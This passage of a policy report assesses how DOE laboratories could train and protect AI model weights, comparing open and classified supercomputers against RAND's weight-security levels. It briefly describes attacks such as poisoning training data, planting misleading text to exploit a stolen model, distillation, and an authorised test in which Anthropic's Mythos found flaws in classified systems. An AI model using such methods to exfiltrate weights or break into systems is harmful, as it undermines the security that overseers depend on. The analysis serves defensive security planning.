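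The December 2025 report lists AI among DOE's main challenges. It calls for a comprehensive framework to govern how the department develops and uses AI, and for better organised data. DOE replied that it was writing an AI strategy and compliance plan that would deal with security and ethics. The DOE Office of Inspector General treats the theft of intellectual property as a separate challenge and discusses it in terms of research grants and vetting, although a trained model is both an AI system and intellectual property that could be stolen.

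An audit of the Genesis platform may already be under way, or one may exist that is too sensitive to publish. The evaluation for fiscal year 2024 began in January 2024 and came out in August 2025, so an audit that started when President Trump signed the Genesis order could easily run into mid-2027. By then the laboratories may have trained several models.

A useful audit could cover just one unreleased model. The auditors could ask the laboratory for a list of every copy of the model's weights and everyone who can read them, including vendors' staff. They could then search the storage systems for copies missing from the list, and try to send a large dummy file out of the network to see whether anyone notices.

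## Open or classified computers for training government models

A DOE laboratory could train a large model on an open supercomputer, which outside scientists log in to over the internet, or on a classified one behind an air gap. It might later rent space in one of the private data centres that DOE wants companies to build on its land. El Capitan, Livermore's classified supercomputer, is fast enough to train a far larger model than any the laboratories have trained so far, but weapons scientists already need the machine and most AI engineers lack the clearance to use it.

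### The machines and their status

TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives the power use of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. The three machines' scores did not change in the November edition, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Accelerators are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. A dash marks a missing figure.

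| Machine | Accelerators | Power (MW) | Owner | Status | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (open) | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | 24.6 | DOE, at Oak Ridge | Running | Open science |
| Aurora (open) | About 64,000 Intel Max | 38.7 | DOE, at Argonne | Running | Open science |
| Lux (open) | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | – | DOE, with AMD investment | Opened November 2026 | Half Genesis, half paying users |
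| Discovery (open) | AMD MI430X | – | DOE, at Oak Ridge | Expected 2028 | AI and simulation |
| Equinox (open) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | – | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Planned | Genesis research |
| Solstice (open) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 200 | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Planned | Genesis research |
| Vision (open) | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | NNSA, at Los Alamos | Expected 2027–28 | Unclassified science and AI |
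| El Capitan (classified) | About 45,000 AMD MI300A | 29.7 | NNSA, at Livermore | Running | Weapons simulation |
| Venado (classified) | About 2,500 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Under 2 | NNSA, at Los Alamos | Running | Weapons research, OpenAI's o3 |
| Mission (classified) | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | NNSA, at Los Alamos | Expected 2027–28 | Weapons simulation and AI |
| Data centres on DOE land | – | – | Private developers | DOE seeking proposals since 2025 | Commercial AI |

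The planned dates are uncertain. In October 2025 the Department of Energy said Lux would be ready in early 2026, but it opened to scientists only in November of that year, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* also promised Equinox for 2026, but in mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Los Alamos will also get its new machines later than Vox reported. NNSA (2026) expected only a first test server that summer, with full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028.

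In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how to build a centre with 100,000 graphics processors, according to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026). Nvidia would be the anchor partner, and private investors would have to provide at least $6 billion in the first 18 months. The size and supplier match Solstice's, so this is probably the same project under a new name. Lockwood had noted that it was unclear who would pay for Solstice or where it would be built. The request places the new centre at Argonne but leaves open its governance, user access and division of computing time, according to *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (Washington Technology, 2026). Anyone who wants rules for protecting weights there should propose them now, before investors buy the right to use the machine.

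### How long a large run would take

A training run of 10²⁵ operations would use about eight times as much computing as Arcee used for Trinity Large. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, this would be enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computing than this poses systemic risk.

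The time in seconds is

t = C / (s × P)

where C is the number of operations, P is the machine's peak speed and s is the share of that peak that the training achieves. The estimates below assume a fifth (s = 0.2) and use rated speeds in a 16-bit number format common in training.

- Aurora's processors have a combined peak of about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A fifth of that is 5.8 × 10¹⁸, so the run takes 1.7 million seconds, or 20 days.
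- El Capitan's 45,000 chips, at about 980 trillion operations per second each, have a peak of 4.4 × 10¹⁹. A fifth is 8.8 × 10¹⁸, so the run takes 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days.

| Machine | Peak (10¹⁸ operations per second) | Whole machine | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, if built | 250 | 2 days | 9 days |
| El Capitan | 44 | 13 days | 52 days |
| Aurora | 29 | 20 days | 79 days |
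| Equinox, if built | 25 | 23 days | 93 days |
| Frontier | 14 | 40 days | 160 days |
| Lux | 10 | 58 days | 230 days |
| Venado | 2.5 | 230 days | 2.5 years |

These figures differ greatly from those in press releases and rankings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives 2,200 exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second) for Solstice and Equinox together, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* cautions that this number needs interpretation. It equals 20 quadrillion operations per second per chip, which a Blackwell chip reaches only in a very low-precision number format and under favourable conditions. In 16-bit format, the chip reaches about an eighth of that. The TOP500 ranking understates training capacity because its main test uses the high-precision arithmetic that physics simulations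 need. Lux scored a sixth as much as Frontier on that test, but it has about 70 per cent of Frontier's peak for training.

A fifth of peak is a reasonable guess. The Huginn team got about 30 per cent on Frontier with a small model that was easy to spread across the machine. A larger model would lose more time to communication between processors and to breakdowns. A separate test of mixed-precision arithmetic gives a rough check. TOP500's *El Capitan retains #1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* (2025) put El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier in the top three places, and by June 2026 the fourth-placed machine had reached 7.92 exaflops, so each of the three presumably exceeds that. The test suits the hardware better than training does, so 8.8 exaflops for El Capitan may be slightly optimistic, while the figure for Frontier is probably cautious.

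The table covers one successful run. The engineers would also need smaller experiments beforehand, and probably some restarts.

### Finding the time on a busy machine

El Capitan would need only 13 days, less than 4 per cent of a year, but it is never idle for that long. In a request for information, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that better models of the nuclear stockpile need "orders of magnitude greater computational resources than are currently available." The laboratory hopes to buy its next supercomputer, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, NNSA would have to delay some weapons simulations to train a large model, and it would probably do so only for a model that helped with weapons work. Such a model would fit NNSA's role in the Genesis Mission, since the agency is to concentrate on classified AI, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026).

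The open machines are busy too, and INCITE already turns away most new proposals. Lux is more promising because the Oak Ridge National Laboratory reserves half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year for Genesis. The example run would take about 700,000 node-hours, or 40 per cent of a year's Genesis share. DOE would have to take that time from projects such as designing fusion plants and forecasting river flows in the Tennessee Valley.

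Paying customers get the other half of Lux and must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. AMD uses some of that half for its own development and testing. A government model trained on Lux would share the machine with companies, some of which might be developing competing models.

DOE can also move a machine from one network to the other. In 2024 Los Alamos staff said they would eventually transfer a portion of Venado to classified work but had no timeline for putting classified information on it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*. OpenAI's models were not going to run on Venado then. About a year later the machine was running o3 on a classified network, and several unclassified projects had lost access to it.

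### Staff, software and data

Training a large model takes specialists who can find out why a run has slowed or why the error has suddenly jumped. DOE could recruit them from almost any country to work on Frontier, but on El Capitan they would have to be US citizens with Q clearances, and the clearance investigation can take months. The weapons laboratories have cleared staff who know how to run very large machines, and some of them have trained language models together. But a laboratory could not easily bring in an expert for a week when a run went wrong.

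Software updates also take longer to reach classified machines. Los Alamos scientists regularly use PyTorch, a free library for building AI models, according to Nextgov/FCW. An engineer can download a corrected version to an open machine in minutes, but someone has to bring it to an air-gapped machine on approved media, presumably after a check. The delay can also help, because other users may discover a doctored update before it reaches the classified machine.

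Companies can help much more with open computers than with classified ones. Credits for a company's cloud can't be used on an air-gapped machine, and the company's engineers could not log in to one to fix a fault. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that technology companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium in October 2026. Anthropic was among them, despite its dispute with the Department of Defense earlier in the year.

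The classified machines have the advantage in data. Lux and Frontier are allowed to hold export-controlled files, and Oak Ridge plans to let Lux hold controlled military data and medical records too, but neither machine is allowed to hold classified documents. El Capitan can use both classified and public text. Moving the public text onto it would be easy, though checking that text for poisoned examples would take far longer. Seventeen trillion tokens of English take up roughly 70 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives.

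Models trained on an open computer are much easier to publish. A laboratory that trained a model on El Capitan, a classified machine, would need a review before releasing the weights, even if all the training data were public, because reviewers would have to rule out exposure to classified information.

### Private data centres on federal land

In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 sites that might suit AI data centres, including Los Alamos, Sandia and Argonne. It said the sites could offer electricity, secure locations and the chance to work with the laboratories. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By October it had asked for proposals for all but Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

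Their main attraction for training is size. The two largest commercial AI sites together have the equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). El Capitan has the equivalent of roughly 45,000. A site half as large as those two combined could finish the example run in about 13 hours at a fifth of its peak speed. A developer on DOE land might build something much smaller, but it would still have newer chips than El Capitan and engineers whose job is training models.

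The fences and guards at a "secure location" make it harder to walk out with a drive, but they don't stop someone from copying a model's weights over the network, which the developer would presumably run. DOE's clearance rules would not apply to the developer's staff just because the building stands on federal land. If DOE trained a valuable model there, the contract would have to specify who could read the weights, who could approve a transfer and what would happen to the checkpoints. Without those terms, the government would have the same protection as any other cloud customer.

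### Choosing between open and classified training

Open machines are the obvious choice for most scientific models. If DOE intends to publish the weights, secrecy would mostly slow the work and keep out people who could improve it. Universities also want access to any new capacity. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, urged Argonne to keep access affordable for researchers at smaller institutions and to let them log in through their campus systems. The first request is a fair condition for a public laboratory's support. Campus logins would make the centre easier to use, but an intruder who took over a campus account could also get in, so these logins should not give access to storage that holds unreleased weights.

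The argument for classified training is that it protects the model throughout the run. An intruder on the internet cannot reach any checkpoint, and everyone with access has passed a background check. It also lets the laboratory include secret data from the beginning. Cleared insiders could still copy files, as Wen Ho Lee and Jessica Quintana did.

DOE would gain little by guarding a model this closely if a thief could get an equally good one from a company or download it. A model with a dangerous ability that no other available model had would justify the loss of weapons simulation time, even if it had learned only from public text. Everything the laboratories have trained and described publicly so far falls well below that standard.

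### Training in the open and moving the model one way

Splitting the training avoids much of the conflict. The laboratory trains a base model on an open machine with unclassified data, then copies it into a classified network and trains it further on secret documents, sending nothing back. Staff can carry the weights in on drives or send them through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction.

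The weapons laboratories start from model weights that Meta and Nvidia publish and train them on their own documents. In 2024, Los Alamos was also planning to train language models on weapons topics so that a chatbot could help new scientists learn the field, according to Nextgov/FCW.

Further training on the laboratories' own documents would take little computing. If they trained the example model on 2 billion tokens of those documents, the run would take 6 × 100 billion × 2 billion, or 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than an eight-thousandth of the original run. Venado would need 230 days for the original run but, on the same assumptions, only about 40 minutes for the further training. In practice it might take several hours, because short runs are less efficient and the engineers would want to try different settings. The laboratories would still not need to interrupt El Capitan for weeks.

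The arrangement protects the secret documents, the questions that weapons scientists ask, and the version of the weights trained on both. Because the weights never leave, the laboratories do not have to check them for memorised secrets, which they have no validated way to do.

Training the base model on an open computer and then moving the finished weights behind an air gap leaves the model exposed throughout the most compute-intensive part of training. The air gap would not recover a copy already stolen. The thief could study that copy for weaknesses, then try to exploit them in the classified version, for example by planting a misleading passage in a public paper that a weapons scientist was likely to show the model.

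If someone had poisoned the base model's training data, the copy on the classified computer would have the same fault. Matching hashes before and after the transfer would prove only that the file did not change on the way.

The classified copy also becomes outdated. Each new base model requires another transfer and another round of classified training, and any improvement the classified team makes must stay on the classified system unless reviewers agree to release a description of the method.

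Splitting training between open and classified computers therefore works best when the base model is already public, as it is in the weapons laboratories' joint project. If DOE wanted to keep the base model private, the open stage would need separate storage and limits on outgoing network traffic, neither of which an ordinary project on Frontier has. After the weights were safely copied to the classified computer, the laboratory could delete all copies on the open one, including checkpoints.

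## Classified-computing protections set against proposed security levels for weights

DOE wrote its rules for classified computers to protect nuclear secrets. RAND designed its five security levels for model weights, so they give a rough measure of how well DOE's rules would protect a model. A classified network at a weapons laboratory has the physical isolation and vetted staff that RAND expects at its highest level, but it probably lacks some safeguards that RAND expects at lower levels, such as limits on how fast data can leave the network. An ordinary project on an open supercomputer gets little more protection than the lowest level provides.

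### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and the government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. Each security level (SL) describes a system that should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. The table lists the class of attacker for each level and the main safeguards that the level adds.

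| Level | Attacker | Rough resources | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | Restricted access, logs, multifactor login, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | 1 person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, hardware login keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, insider-threat programme |
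| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, audited hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, protection fit for Top Secret intelligence |

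RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same class because defending against each costs about the same. Insiders have far less money and skill, but they already have access. Confidential computing uses special processor features to keep data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

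RAND asked experts to score how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for the relevant attack, then adjusted the results after further discussion. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore those eight.

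No level guarantees safety. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading states, but RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If a system stops 95 per cent of them and one country makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would be enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data and about whether a developer must cut the number of people who can read the weights to the low tens. The upper levels are closer to informed opinion than to tested engineering. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require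 help from the national security agencies.

### Additions in 2025 and 2026

Two outside assessments put the leading AI companies of 2025 in the lower half of the scale. Lisa Thiergart, a specialist in AI security, estimated in a talk titled *Security* that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said no company met SL3. The companies may have improved since.

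AI companies' published commitments were weak too. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was also lead author on the RAND study, reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models with comparable risks. Companies revise these policies often, so this account may be out of date.

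RAND has since extended its scale to the techniques behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five matching levels for these techniques, and allow a developer to choose a different level for them than for its weights. At the top levels, the developer would have to divide staff into small groups that know only part of the work, and restrict researchers' travel and communication. These rules would disrupt a company more than securing the file that holds the weights, because researchers use the techniques every day.

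The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published its first draft. The group wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. Its main requirements include:

- an air-gapped network, with the weights in smaller and stricter zones called weight enclaves;
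- a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives;
- shielded rooms that meet US intelligence agencies' construction standards;
- two authorised people together in the most sensitive areas;
- digitally signed code on the chips that use the weights.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they and their employers don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft builds on the government catalogue of security controls that contains the moderate baseline used for Frontier and Aurora, so adopting it would mean adding to rules that DOE already uses.

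The chips pose a difficulty as well as the buildings. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor to help protect their memory, and makers of such chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. Argonne's planned Solstice machine would use 100,000 Blackwell chips. If DOE wants to store closely held weights there, it should settle the security requirements before buying the hardware, since chip designers need years to add new protections.

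The draft would also complicate work on the weapons laboratories' joint model. The laboratories exchange 130-gigabyte copies of its weights over a network, but the draft restricts each enclave to one site, so they would probably have to carry the copies on drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training across several sites impractical, and they ask whether anyone can secure long-distance links against state attackers well enough to make the drives unnecessary.

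### DOE's published rules

DOE has been rewriting its security rules. By 13 August 2026, it had revised or cancelled about 58 directives, including 34 in Lawrence Berkeley's contract, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The laboratory says the changes do not compromise security.

DOE's new order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), moves the department to a "risk-based" way of assigning guards and money. Its stated focus includes the most dangerous categories of nuclear material. Weights are not an established category like plutonium, so a laboratory that wanted similar priority for a very capable model would have to argue that losing it would also be a grave risk.

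*FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the rules that bind Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory. The new order was added to the list on 18 August and several older security orders were removed, but the orders on personnel security, insider threats and counterintelligence remained. Contracts for the weapons laboratories may differ.

Several sets of rules protect classified computing. DOE's information security order (approved 2011, since amended) binds NNSA and the laboratories' contractors. A separate order covers nuclear weapon data, according to DOE's *Classified Matter Protection and Control* (2013). *10 CFR Part 1016* applies to private companies that hold Restricted Data under a DOE permit, and has sections on security areas, guards, permission to make copies, accounting for Secret documents, and computers.

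Everyone who handles classified files is covered by clearances and continuous vetting. DOE also has a stricter Human Reliability Program for people in especially sensitive jobs, such as those who work on nuclear explosives. People in the program have yearly medical and supervisory reviews and random drug and alcohol tests. Administrators of classified supercomputers are not automatically included, although they may be able to copy every file on the machines they run.

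Two-person rules also come from nuclear work, where they prevent anyone from being alone with a weapon or a large amount of plutonium. It is unclear how widely the laboratories apply such a rule to people who copy classified files. DOE checks its contractors for foreign ownership, control or influence, a subject covered in its *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024). A DOE manual on classified computers (1999), now cancelled, already had a section on examining hardware and software.

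The public knows least about emission controls. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data. DOE had a Technical Security Program, previously called Technical Surveillance Countermeasures, to deal with eavesdropping (DOE, 2015), but it restricted the countermeasures section of an earlier information security manual to official use (DOE, 2005).

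### How the protections compare

An asterisk marks a judgement based on incomplete public evidence. "Match" means the DOE protection has broadly the same purpose and strength as RAND's safeguard.

| DOE protection | Closest RAND safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q clearance | Vetting to Top Secret standard (SL5) | Match |
| Continuous vetting and reliability checks | Advanced insider-threat programme and integrity tests (SL4) | Partial* |
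| Guarded areas | Guards, entry logs and bans on personal devices (SL3–SL4) | Match* |
| Air gap | Completely isolated network (SL5) | Partial |
| Accounting for disks and documents | Central storage and tracking of every copy (SL2–SL3) | Partial |
| Need-to-know | Very few people able to read the weights (SL3) | Partial* |
| Two-person rules | More than one person's approval for access to weights (SL3) | Partial* |
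| Foreign-ownership and supply-chain checks | Audited hardware and verified software (SL4) | Partial* |
| Emission controls | Protection against eavesdropping and leaked signals (SL4–SL5) | Partial* |
| None confirmed for weights | Hardware limit on outgoing data (SL4) | Gap* |
| None confirmed for weights | Confidential computing (SL4) | Gap* |

The air gap blocks attacks over the internet, but it only partly matches the proposed protections because the classified network connects several laboratories and serves many users. A person with a login at Livermore may be able to reach a system at Los Alamos, and the laboratories have written scripts to speed up large transfers between the two. RAND recommends slowing such transfers when the files are weights.

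DOE's accounting for media does not match the proposed security levels for weights because DOE counts objects. A disk can be in its proper place, with the right bar code, while someone copies its contents onto another disk. To protect weights, a laboratory would need to track every time someone reads the file, as well as the disk that holds it.

For the supply chain, RAND's SL4 requires an audit of the source code in all hardware, and SL5 allows only extremely reliable suppliers. The weapons laboratories use Nvidia chips and free software such as PyTorch and NVFlare. They may inspect these products closely, but few laboratories could audit a modern AI chip without the manufacturer's help.

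DOE's approach to cybersecurity also means that no single answer applies to all laboratories. DOE's *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program* (2024) lets each part of the department adapt its security and delegates decisions about risk to "the lowest appropriate level". Two laboratories could therefore protect the same model very differently without breaking any rule. According to RAND, this kind of flexibility lets a laboratory choose safeguards that suit its work, but a laboratory can also follow the rules and remain insecure.

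### Rating open and classified machines

RAND's levels are cumulative, so one missing safeguard can keep a system at a lower level even if it has others from SL5. RAND also accepts that an organisation may achieve the same protection in a different way, and the ratings below allow some room for that.

| System | Rating | Main obstacle to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, ordinary project | SL1, with parts of SL2 | Members can download the weights |
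| Frontier, separate file system for sensitive data | SL2*, if Oak Ridge also banned downloads | Project members can read the whole file |
| Classified weapons-laboratory network | About SL3*, with parts of SL4 and SL5 | No confirmed hardware limits or confidential computing |

Frontier has many of the basic safeguards, including logs, regular account reviews and login codes from a security token. But SL2 requires a developer to keep weights only on servers and track the copies, while an ordinary Frontier user may copy a checkpoint to a laptop without telling anyone. The login codes are also weaker than the hardware keys in SL2, because a hacker with a fake login page can trick a user into entering one. Even under SL1, sensitive data should stay inside the organisation, and an ordinary project meets that standard only if its members choose to keep the weights there.

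Aurora would probably get a similar rating because it follows the same moderate baseline. That baseline is also lower than the federal "High" standard that RAND expects at SL4.

The separate file system for medical and military data solves several of these problems by restricting membership and encrypting transfers. If Oak Ridge banned downloads of the weights and required stronger login keys, a project on that system would be close to SL2. Its own members would still be a threat, but SL2 isn't designed to stop them. To reach SL3, the laboratory would have to restrict most members to using the model through software that doesn't give them access to the weights.

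The classified network is harder to rate because fewer details are public. It seems to meet the part of SL3 that covers crime syndicates, which would have great difficulty reaching a system behind guards and an air gap. Its defence against insiders is less certain, because two cleared employees at Los Alamos took files home. The laboratory has since secured its computer ports and DOE has improved its insider-threat programme, but GAO still considers two of its own recommendations incomplete.

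On a strict reading, the network might therefore reach only SL2*, because nobody has publicly confirmed that the laboratories restrict access to weights as SL3 requires. That rating seems too harsh, since it would rank an air-gapped machine with cleared users alongside a well-run commercial cloud. SL4 would be too generous, because it requires specialised hardware between the weights and every outside connection, which a system that merely runs a commercial model is unlikely to have.

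The network's formal approval also falls short of SL5. RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information from sensitive intelligence sources, while Livermore's secure computing facility is for material up to Secret Restricted Data. DOE protects Secret nuclear data unusually strictly, so the practical difference may be small*.

### Where the nuclear model fits weights poorly

A model's weights have to be in processor memory whenever anyone uses the model, which may be all day, whereas a laboratory can lock a warhead drawing in a safe until someone needs it. Locks and encrypted drives protect only the copies that aren't in use. An administrator or intruder who controls the running machine may be able to read the weights from memory, which is why RAND's experts strongly favored confidential computing.

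Nuclear security also depends on limiting how many people can read secret material. But a model is useful because many people can query it, and Venado already serves scientists at three laboratories. Most of them need only the answers, which a narrow software interface can provide without giving them access to the weights. A determined user could still collect a huge number of answers and train another model to imitate them. RAND counts this technique, called distillation, as one way to steal a model.

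The nuclear approach would not work for a model offered to the public, because customers could not reach a model behind an air gap. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states.

Weights change much more often than most weapon designs. The Huginn team saved about 350 checkpoints, mostly within a month, and each would need an inventory entry. Librarians who count disks every week could not keep up with a large training programme. Software could register each checkpoint automatically and delete old ones on schedule, but the laboratory would need to protect the register from the people whose copying it records.

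Model weights also lose value faster than Restricted Data. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. Matching a model that took $80 million of computing to train could then cost about $10 million, even if chip prices stayed the same. Restricted Data never becomes public automatically, and a similar rule for weights would leave laboratories guarding obsolete files. A better rule would require officials to review a model's protection at least once a year and end it when an equally capable model is freely available.

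A clearance investigation can take months and a secure building takes years, so a laboratory that starts preparing after it has trained a valuable model may not finish until the model no longer needs protection. DOE would therefore have to build the facility for future models without knowing how capable they will be.

### Where it fits well

Physical isolation may work better for weights than it did for bomb designs. A visiting scientist can carry an idea out in his head or reveal it with an analogy, as one American did in China. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so a thief has to move a very large file, and guards, blocked ports and limits on outgoing data can all target that transfer.

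The laboratories also have an advantage in vetting staff. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. DOE already has federal investigators, a legal basis for background checks, and employees who accept those checks as part of the job. Vetting would not catch everyone, but a company would need years to build an equivalent system.

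Need-to-know rules may be more useful for training methods than for weights, because methods can leak through conversation, as weapon designs do. The weapons laboratories have divided knowledge of those designs among their staff since the Manhattan Project. They also know the drawbacks of this approach. Researchers who cannot discuss their work solve problems more slowly and may repeat one another's mistakes.

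### The Mythos tests of classified systems

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, and the company tightly limits who can use it. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." Warner said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

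An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account on 23 June, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it had found weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that the test was authorised and that no outsider had broken in.

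The official's account is safer to rely on. Warner was repeating someone else's information in a brief remark, and people often say "broke into" when testers have only found a way in that might work. But the official was anonymous, and the government has an interest in making its classified systems seem secure. Warner could still be right if Mythos exploited the flaws later in the test.

Neither account names the systems, so it is unclear whether the tests included any of DOE's. It is also unclear whether the testers connected Mythos to the networks from inside. If they did, the tests showed nothing about whether an outsider could cross an air gap. They would still be relevant to the risk from a spy who had got a similar tool onto a classified machine, or from an employee who misused an AI model already installed there.

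The tests also make RAND's ratings less certain. In 2024 the researchers scored what attackers could do at the time, and warned that this might change. An AI model that quickly finds flaws could let a small criminal group attempt operations that used to need a large intelligence service. It might also get through several layers of software that were supposed to be independent. The rating of about SL3 for the classified network is based on RAND's 2024 assessment of attackers, so it may overstate the network's protection against attackers with such tools.

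Other organisations probably have similar tools. SecurityWeek reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were asking the administration to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down how unusual the models were. Defenders can use the same tools, and the agencies presumably wanted the test to help them repair the flaws, though repairs may take longer on air-gapped systems.

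The government's responses have mainly addressed what such models can do and who may use them. In June 2026 President Trump established a voluntary process that lets officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. The administration also ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for every customer. As SecurityWeek describes them, neither measure specifies how well a developer should protect its weights.

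### Whether the laboratories should hold highly capable models

Nevo makes the clearest case for a facility modelled on the national laboratories. He argues that companies will spend too little on security because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and could fall behind competitors if they spent heavily. He wants DOE or the Department of Defense to lead construction of SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and a partnership with private organisations would run them much as contractors run DOE's laboratories.

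Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined state, and he does not propose putting the best models in the laboratories' present computer rooms. His argument supports the laboratories' form of management more than their current security. His proposal would also take a long time to carry out, so it offers little protection for models that companies are training now.

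OpenAI has already trusted Los Alamos with a copy of o3, and Gil wants the Genesis Mission to create frontier models for science. Both are reasons to expect that the laboratories will hold more valuable weights, though neither OpenAI nor Gil has argued publicly that the laboratories would protect weights better than companies. If the government restricts a model to Americans, a weapons laboratory could keep using it on cleared networks when a company might have to disable it, because everyone with a DOE clearance is a citizen.

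The SL5 Task Force instead plans to help AI companies protect their own weights. A model would then stay with the organisation that trained it, and the engineers who understand it could keep working on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly expects companies to seek help from intelligence agencies at the higher security levels. Both proposals are alternatives to government custody, and neither specifically criticises DOE's laboratories.

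The strongest evidence against the laboratories comes from reports on other subjects. Rudman's panel concluded in 1999 that DOE resisted security reforms and that staff did not take them seriously enough. More recently, the Inspector General's auditors found that none of six sites was effective at stopping someone from taking data out of the network. Their ratings covered unclassified systems, so they count more against using an open laboratory than against using Venado.

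A company may also object to losing control of its model. Anthropic has raised concerns about how the military would use its AI, and it would have as little control over a copy at a weapons laboratory as OpenAI has over its model on Venado. The government would see this lack of company control as an advantage, because it would not want a company to be able to interrupt nuclear work. A contract could list permitted uses, but the developer would have to rely on the government to report any violation.

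The choice also depends on how many copies exist, since a laboratory cannot protect the ones that a company keeps to serve its customers. Government custody makes more sense for a model that a laboratory trained itself, or one that its developer has agreed to remove from other computers. Even then, DOE should use a classified network, since the open machines would need extensive changes just to keep project members from taking the weights.

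Nevo also suggests a cheaper first step, in which the government builds small facilities that only run finished models and uses them to test safeguards and train staff before building anything larger. These facilities could also house a model whose developer learns only after training that it needs much stronger protection. Venado already runs a finished model for cleared users, so DOE could begin there by adding a hardware limit on outgoing data, requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, and asking an outside team to try to steal a dummy file.
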